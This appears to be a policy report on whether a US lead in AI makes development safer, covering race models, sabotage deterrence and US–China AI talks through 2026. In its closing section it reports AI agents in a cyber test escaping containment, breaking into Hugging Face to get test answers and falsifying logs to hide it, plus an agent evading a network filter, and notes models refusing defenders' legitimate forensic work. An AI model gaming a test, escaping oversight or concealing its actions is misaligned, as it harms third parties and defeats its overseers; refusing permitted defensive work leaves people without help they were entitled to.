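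## Whether a technological lead makes AI safer

American officials who want to stay ahead of China say that a lead protects the country, partly because a developer that is ahead has time to be careful. Their critics reply that the effort to stay ahead uses up that time. A company with a four-month lead can spend those months testing its model or building the next one, and if it always builds the next one, the lead doesn't make it more careful. Who is right depends on how large the lead is, how rivals react to it, and how the leaders have used it so far.

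### How far ahead the United States is

Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They give models from both sides the same tests and find the leader's newest model that the follower can match. If a Chinese model from June does as well as an American one from February, the gap is four months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has varied between four and 14 months.

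Other estimates compare open models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the leading open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese and the best American models were closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two Chinese open models with closed American ones on cyber tasks alone.

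| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many kinds of test | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many kinds of test | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models, several kinds of test | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

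The four-month figure is lower than the others partly because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one scores higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the gap grows to six months. Epoch also puts the gap at eight points on its index, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the best score has been rising by 14 points a year.

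The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

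The gap has narrowed on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best American models from February. It got as far as an American model from November 2025 in a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare.

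That estimate is limited because GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and the result doesn't show how soon an open model will match them. Later in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

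### What a few months could buy

Suppose an American company is four months ahead of its Chinese rival and both advance at the same speed. If the company finishes a model and holds it back for extra tests, it has at most four months before the rival catches up. If spies copy the model in the first week, the lead shrinks to almost nothing. To finish six months of tests before the rival catches up, the company would need either a larger lead or an agreement under which the rival waits too.

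The company can make this choice easier by training its next model while it tests the current one. It then falls behind only in the products it sells. But this doesn't help when the danger arises inside the laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

History suggests that theft is a serious threat to a technological lead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research at the end. He therefore rejects plans to delay that research until powerful AI is almost ready. Katzke and Futerman (2025) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, writing that perfect security is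 impossible and that the safety buffer people cite to justify fast development would be "completely absent". That seems too strong, because a rival that stole a model but lacked the chips to run it at scale would still be behind at first. But a government that relies on its lead for safety also needs good security to keep that lead.

A national lead also differs from a company's lead. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, scored 151.6. An American company that waited four months would probably have lost its place to another American company well before China caught up. The United States can therefore use its lead to be cautious only if its companies wait together or the government makes them wait.

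### Why close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the idea that rivalry makes developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between zero and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

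The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.25. It would then have only about a 25% chance of avoiding disaster, but losing is worth nothing to it, so it takes the chance. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.25. The second team would then have to give up all its precautions to compete, which would gain it nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its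 choice alone, and it carries a 75% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.8 would reduce the chance of disaster in the example to 20%. This is as much an argument for better relations as for a large lead, because halving the enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety level as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster. A high *μ* means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

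| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, ability matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, ability matters more (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Half enmity, cutting corners matters more (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, AI is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think that a rival is just behind it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too. When teams can see each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader cuts corners if the second team is close. The last row, with lower enmity and large gains from cutting corners, is an exception, because there it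 is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

These results depend on four strong assumptions. The first is that the first team to finish wins everything, so a careful loser cannot recover later. The second is that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work, such as making an AI agent follow its instructions, also improves the product. The third is that only the winner can cause a disaster. The fourth is that teams judge the danger correctly, which excludes the case of a government that wrongly believes its rival is level with it and races harder than the facts warrant.

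### When safety research or a lead backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between two states over time. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would harm both states and be worse than losing the race.

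Safety research can sometimes make such a race more dangerous, because a state that would have held back a very dangerous technology may deploy a somewhat less dangerous one. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is behind, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger again, since both states would already be deploying their most powerful version.

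This is not a reason to stop AI safety research. Stafford and colleagues found that the problem shrinks as rivals grow more hostile, because bitter rivals deploy their riskiest technology anyway, so any safety improvement helps. American and Chinese companies also already release their models quickly. The warning applies better to technology that governments are still holding back, such as a fully autonomous weapon that engineers have made slightly more reliable.

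According to the same paper, a clear lead is safer than a close race if enmity is moderate or the state that is behind has almost no chance of winning. But if enmity is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, a clear lead is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is not far behind and knows that the only way to win is to cut a corner. If the runner drew level, they would have a reasonable chance of winning honestly.

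China in 2026 looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one, since it is several months behind and has strong developers of its own. If enmity is high enough, American export controls could therefore keep China where it has the most reason to gamble. A much larger American lead might remove that temptation, but the United States would have to pass through the dangerous stage first. The three researchers warn against using their results as a general argument for widening or narrowing a gap. Reducing enmity is more reliable, since it never raises the risk in their model.

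Stafford and colleagues make different assumptions from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, progress comes at a fixed rate, so neither state can speed up by spending more, and each state can see what the other knows. Where several outcomes are possible, they focus on the least dangerous one, so real governments that fail to coordinate could do worse. Their main results held when they added more competitors and when they dropped the assumption that the technology eventually becomes perfectly safe. But both papers assume that a race ends with a decisive winner. If AI gives its leaders only a series of temporary advantages, states have less reason to take risks for any one of them.

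Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider an agreement that might replace a larger lead. The laggard promises not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No court has to enforce the agreement, because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. Sharing technology with China in this way would roughly reverse current American policy on chips.

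### The threat of sabotage

A country that is behind in AI does not have to catch up if it can stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, a much narrower meaning than the Trump administration has since given the word.

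Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing to build superintelligent AI threatens every other state. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it succeeds, it may gain enough power to dominate its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, and could do so by disrupting the training through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centres. Since each great power knows that the others can do this, none of them dares to try for sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations among the leading AI powers.

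A common argument for keeping ahead, which Abiri traces to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, is that a great imbalance of power keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect the weaker side to attack while it still can. They point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. In their view, the United States can safely be somewhat ahead, but a lead would be most dangerous if it seemed about to become permanent.

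*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics of the theory, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Abecassis has set out changes that he thinks MAIM needs to work as deterrence.

A basic difficulty is that nobody knows which steps in AI development are forbidden. A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack because it may look like an ordinary company training its next product. A government may therefore attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance which steps would bring which response, and to allow some view into their data centres. They admit that setting such thresholds and watching a rival's projects are messy problems with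 no purely technical solution.

Sabotage may also fail to stop an AI project for long. A company can keep copies of a half-trained model and resume training elsewhere, and a software breakthrough would survive the destruction of a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues regard sabotage as relatively easy. A defender of their theory can add that a delay may be enough, since the saboteur can strike again and investors will not pay for the same training run forever. That reply is fairly good for projects that need enormous data centres, but much weaker if developers learn to build powerful systems with less computing power.

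The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments start with covert operations and put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They can also argue that a successful threat never has to be carried out. But even with these precautions, Beijing could still mistake a runaway American AI agent for the start of a sabotage campaign.

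The theory therefore gives the two governments a reason to explain themselves to each other, which its authors also want. It is much less convincing as a claim that the situation is already stable. Neither government has publicly said which AI project it would attack, so any threat is too unclear to deter much.

### What the leaders did in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic offers some evidence of how leading AI companies use their position. Anthropic had promised to pause the development of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* from the news site Semafor.

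The new rule fits the argument for keeping ahead, since it makes caution depend on having a lead. But it may produce little caution. Google and OpenAI were releasing models of similar strength within weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have had a significant lead. A wider national lead over China would not have changed this, because the closest competitors were American.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The company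 would resume training only once it was confident it had further safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses count against the simplest race models, because OpenAI stopped even though it had strong rivals. One likely reason is that the models leave out the lawsuits, official investigations and frightened customers that a company faces after causing an accident. But the pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes a company more cautious. OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had failed, not because it had planned to use its lead for longer tests. The two-week pause in August took up only about an eighth of a four-month lead, so it does not show what the company would do if safety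 required a six-month pause.

In late September 2026, while some industry leaders were urging caution, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet US government testers had measured an eight-month lead over DeepSeek's best model, which was, on paper, enough time for a six-month test programme. Trump has not said how large the lead would have to be before the country could give up some of it to be more cautious.

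## What official US–China talks on AI have produced since 2023

A country that leads in AI by a few months has little time to be careful unless its rival is careful too, and only the two governments can arrange for both to be careful. American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at all six of their meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Officials also held at least two rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026.

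An agreement from these talks is worth more if the governments wrote it down, if both describe it the same way, if it says who has to act, and if someone could detect a violation. An agreement that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful, but a spoken promise that only one government mentions gives the other side very little to rely on.

### From Woodside to Busan

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
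|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety | Government talks on AI, in a list of areas for dialogue and cooperation |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | The same commitment on nuclear weapons |
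| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No AI item in the White House's list of results | AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation |

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, that their governments should talk about AI. The White House presented the talks as a way to make AI safer. The Chinese government listed them alongside drug control, military contacts and passenger flights, and did not say they would be about safety. That left its officials free to use the talks to complain about American chip controls. The two presidents discussed the subject again by telephone on 2 April 2024, and later that month Blinken announced in Beijing that the first talks would take place within weeks.

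Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans in Geneva, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but their accounts otherwise had little in common. Each government complained about the other country in its account, and neither account included a reply. Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, while the Americans called for a global consensus without saying where governments would reach it. Neither side announced a date for a second meeting.

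The Lima statement of November 2024 is the firmest commitment on AI itself that the talks have produced. Both governments published the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The White House added that the two leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" a year earlier, so American officials may have accepted some Chinese wording to get the sentence they wanted on nuclear weapons.

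The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons does not specify who must exercise that control. It could be a president, or an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends in the few minutes available. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to find out. The commitment may still restrain officials at home, because anyone who proposed automating a launch would have to explain why the country was breaking a published commitment.

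When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they mostly discussed tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. Xi mentioned AI as a possible area for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious disease. Neither government's account of the meeting included a commitment to hold talks on AI.

### Why the talks lapsed and what restarted them

Twenty-eight months passed between the talks in Geneva and those in New York. Sullivan discussed next steps on AI when he visited Beijing in August 2024, but the two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Ryan Hass, the former official who called the Geneva dialogue "shambolic", blamed the two sides' different expectations, and their published accounts support that explanation. The Americans mainly wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss the restrictions on their industry.

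The American officials who had planned the talks left office when the government changed in January 2025. Trump's advisers described AI mainly as a race for dominance. The two countries also spent much of that year in a tariff war, which the Busan meeting paused.

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The White House gave the agreement little prominence. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing also uses. A news agency's summary of the fact sheet, in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, lists new boards for trade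 and investment, aircraft, beef, soybeans, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. The public therefore learned more about the AI talks from Bessent's remark that the two countries would "set up a protocol" than from the official list of results.

Specialists disagreed about what the Beijing summit meant for AI. Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by DigiChina at Stanford University, described the newly announced channels as promising but uncertain. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments' accounts used the word "stability" in different senses. The White House emphasised practical deals, while the Chinese government emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship.

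Fear of criminals probably did more to restart the talks than any change in China. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos five weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, and Bessent wanted the protocol to keep such models from nonstate actors. Rivals can easily discuss a danger from third parties because neither has to admit fault or give anything up. It also helped that Trump and Xi planned several meetings in 2026, because each meeting gave their officials a deadline.

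The July break-in at Hugging Face happened after the talks had resumed, but it may have changed what the Americans asked for. In May, Bessent spoke about best practices. Before the September summit, according to Arab48, he was also discussing uncontrolled AI agents and a formal way for the two governments to communicate about such risks.

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference that month. However, the two presidents had already agreed on talks in May, which weakens this explanation.

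Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side in September in the first official dialogue on AI under Trump. Diplomats and security officials had led the delegations in Geneva, but AI now became part of the economic negotiations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two men meet often, and each can speak directly to his president. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks as well, and neither man's staff would normally respond to a cyberattack.

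### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Stanciuc, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that the Americans planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

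Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. On this American account, the dispute that had divided the delegations in Geneva was off the agenda, and China could not use the AI talks to seek the concession it most wanted.

The two governments gave very different amounts of detail. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), and Li called it "not bad". The state news agency Xinhua described candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on trade, but did not say what the Chinese officials thought of the American proposal (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

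By the end of that week China had accepted at least the outline. Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September, and late the next day the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage on AI. The two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to take place by November 2026, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

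China published its own statement on 26 September. Reuters reported on it, as did the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered questions about the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
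|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to say SI instead of AI | Beijing valued Washington's use of the term |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | A pathway to "AI for good and for all" |
| Wider rules on AI | None in the passage on the dialogue | The United Nations should have a central role |
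| Basis of the relationship | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Respect, fairness and reciprocity |

The last row shows a small movement towards Beijing. In May the White House based the relationship on fairness and reciprocity alone. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the fact sheet, confirms that "respect" appeared in September.

The two governments' names for the dialogue reflect different accounts of its origin. Guo called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", the name China had used for the Geneva meeting. China thus presents the 2026 talks as a continuation of what Biden and Xi began, while the Trump administration presents them as a new dialogue with a new name. Trump claimed in November that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept writing about AI, so any praise may have been a polite way of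 not adopting the term.

The names could also cause incidents to go unreported. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" to mean an extraordinarily powerful system. An official who understood "SI incident" in that sense might not report an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a power company. The White House uses the term more broadly, which should prevent this misunderstanding, provided both sides' experts know it.

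The two presidents also appeared to want different things from the dialogue. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. Trump seems to have meant that he did not want new restrictions, but Xi had not said he opposed them.

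The agreement on an incident channel is less substantial than its headline suggests. As Arab48 noted, the American fact sheet does not name the agencies that will run the channel, explain how it will work or say which incidents require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which had a named government at each end and equipment that both sides tested. By contrast, in September the AI channel had no published procedure and no named office on either side.

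### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to Xinhua's account, published the same day and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This statement is a call for joint action and does not report an agreement or mention armed forces.

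In the Chinese account, by contrast, Trump wanted the two countries to expand their cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Both leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House had not issued its own summary when Head Topics published *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

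The American side of the record consists mainly of interviews and a press conference. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him admitting that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day, at the White House, he said he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

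An arrangement between two presidents would not necessarily contradict Trump's speech in Shenzhen against "globalist regulation". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference. The article quotes Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, who thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent describes the policy in similar terms.

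Bessent gave the only account of the understanding on military AI, in a television interview on 20 November. He described it both as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" and as banning autonomy only in "major military actions". AsiaOne also quotes a third and weakest version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a general could approve the start of an operation and then let machines choose every target for a month.

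VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Xi may have meant his general demand for human control to cover armed forces, in which case China and the United States may agree. Or he may have been speaking in general terms, and Bessent may have heard a more precise promise than Xi made. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a Chinese text that mentions military decisions.

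The difference matters because both armed forces have reasons to let machines act quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

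The leaders could agree on a written text that week when they wanted one. On the day of the summit, China, Russia and the United States released a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Lima commitment on AI and nuclear weapons would have fitted easily into the declaration, but it does not appear in the passages that Global Times quotes from Xinhua.

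### How the results compare

| Result | In writing? | Do both sides state it alike? | Does it say who acts? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside: hold talks on AI | Yes, in separate statements | Mostly | No | Yes, the talks took place |
| Geneva: exchange of views | Yes, in separate statements | No | No | There was no commitment to check |
| Lima: human control over nuclear use | Yes, in separate statements | Yes | Only "human" | No |
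| Busan: possible cooperation on AI | Only by China | No | No | No |
| Beijing: start talks on AI | Apparently not in the American fact sheet | Unclear | Not at first | Yes, the talks took place |
| Washington: continuing dialogue | Yes | Mostly, under different names | Bessent and He lead it | Partly, if the two sides announce meetings |
| Washington: incident channel | Yes | In outline | No | Not yet |
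| Shenzhen: humans in major military decisions | No | No | Only "humans" | No |
| Shenzhen: joint guardrails | No | No | No | No |

Promises to meet are the easiest to make and the easiest to verify, because journalists and the other government can see whether a meeting happened. A continuing dialogue is an improvement on 2025, when the two governments had no official forum on AI, but it does not make any AI system safer until the participants share useful information.

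Promises about the technology are a weaker result, and those made in 2026 are less firm than the one made in 2024. If the Shenzhen understanding exists as Bessent described it, it would cover far more military decisions than the Lima statement, but its form is much weaker. A supporter could reasonably answer that leaders often agree on an idea first and leave the wording to officials, and that Sullivan's negotiators needed more than a year to agree on a single sentence. The understanding will deserve more credit if the promised action plan contains a clause on military AI.

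None of these results limits how powerful an AI model may become or requires a developer to test one, so critics of managed competition can say that three years of diplomacy did not change AI development. But the talks had a narrower purpose, and they are better judged by whether officials could use the incident channel the day after an accident.

Progress on the channel is hard to follow because accounts of the agreement differ. In September the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish it, and Bessent repeated this in a speech on 10 November. Nine days later *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in Brazil's Veja, predicted that the two governments would settle the details within days. The Straits Times described the agreement more cautiously, as one in principle "to explore" a way of notifying each other. If that is accurate, the two sides still had much more to agree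 on than practical details.

### The exchange due in November and the Miami summit

The White House had promised another exchange by November, but it is unclear from public sources whether a separate meeting took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It said their teams had discussed the agenda and participants, in person and online, as part of the economic and trade consultations, but it did not name the attendees. Neither government has confirmed that the delegations met that day, so the list of participants and any results are unknown.

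The two countries may also count these meetings differently. United Daily News calls the September talks the first AI dialogue and places the next one in the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting as late as December. Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first. The Korea Times interpreted the White House's "next exchange" as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times, reporting Bessent's speech, linked the new dialogue to that city. On that reading, the governments kept their promise on 19 November. But the presidents met for only an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so their meeting could not replace a day of work by engineers.

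Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Their most urgent business there is economic. According to AsiaOne, they still have to complete the tariff cuts each side has proposed on about $30 billion of imports, and decide what happens to the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has published plans for an AI agreement in Miami.

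Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By that standard, two modest steps in Miami would be worth more than another general promise of guardrails. The governments could name the offices that will answer the incident channel, and China could confirm or correct Bessent's account of the military understanding. Neither step would require US chip sales or the disclosure of Chinese models.

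## What rivals can usefully tell each other about AI danger

The dialogue the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could include warnings about particular incidents and sharing knowledge of how to make AI safe. Warnings need much more trust. If American engineers describe a better way to isolate an AI agent during a test, Chinese engineers can try it themselves. But officials in Beijing can't test a claim by American officials that a break-in at a Chinese ministry was an accident, so they must decide whether to believe it.

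### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

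No person had ordered an attack. OpenAI had said earlier that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and looked for a way to get them. In one case, a model found a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws.

To Hugging Face, this would have looked like a serious and deliberate attack. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out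 when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government could not have sent a truthful warning until about a week after the attack ended, no matter how fast its line to Beijing was.

SC Media, a security news site, explains that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system for sorting alerts. It then used a Chinese open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to investigate more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wrote that the Chinese model helped contain the incident, and Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack.

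According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had first tried American models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed in-house.

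Xiao's claim is less precise than these accounts but defensible. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had begun containment and forensic work with open-source models before the two companies spoke, and responders need to know what an intruder touched before they can be sure it is gone. But the episode is weak evidence for Xiao's larger point about international cooperation, because Hugging Face downloaded a published model and nobody in China had to help or even know about the attack.

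### How a warning would travel

#### Reporting at home

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and the developer will usually learn of them first. Triolo, the technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would therefore need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describe such systems as underdeveloped in both countries. They still want the governments to start work on a channel now, because dangers are growing quickly and an agreement will take time. They also see some interest from China, whose 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

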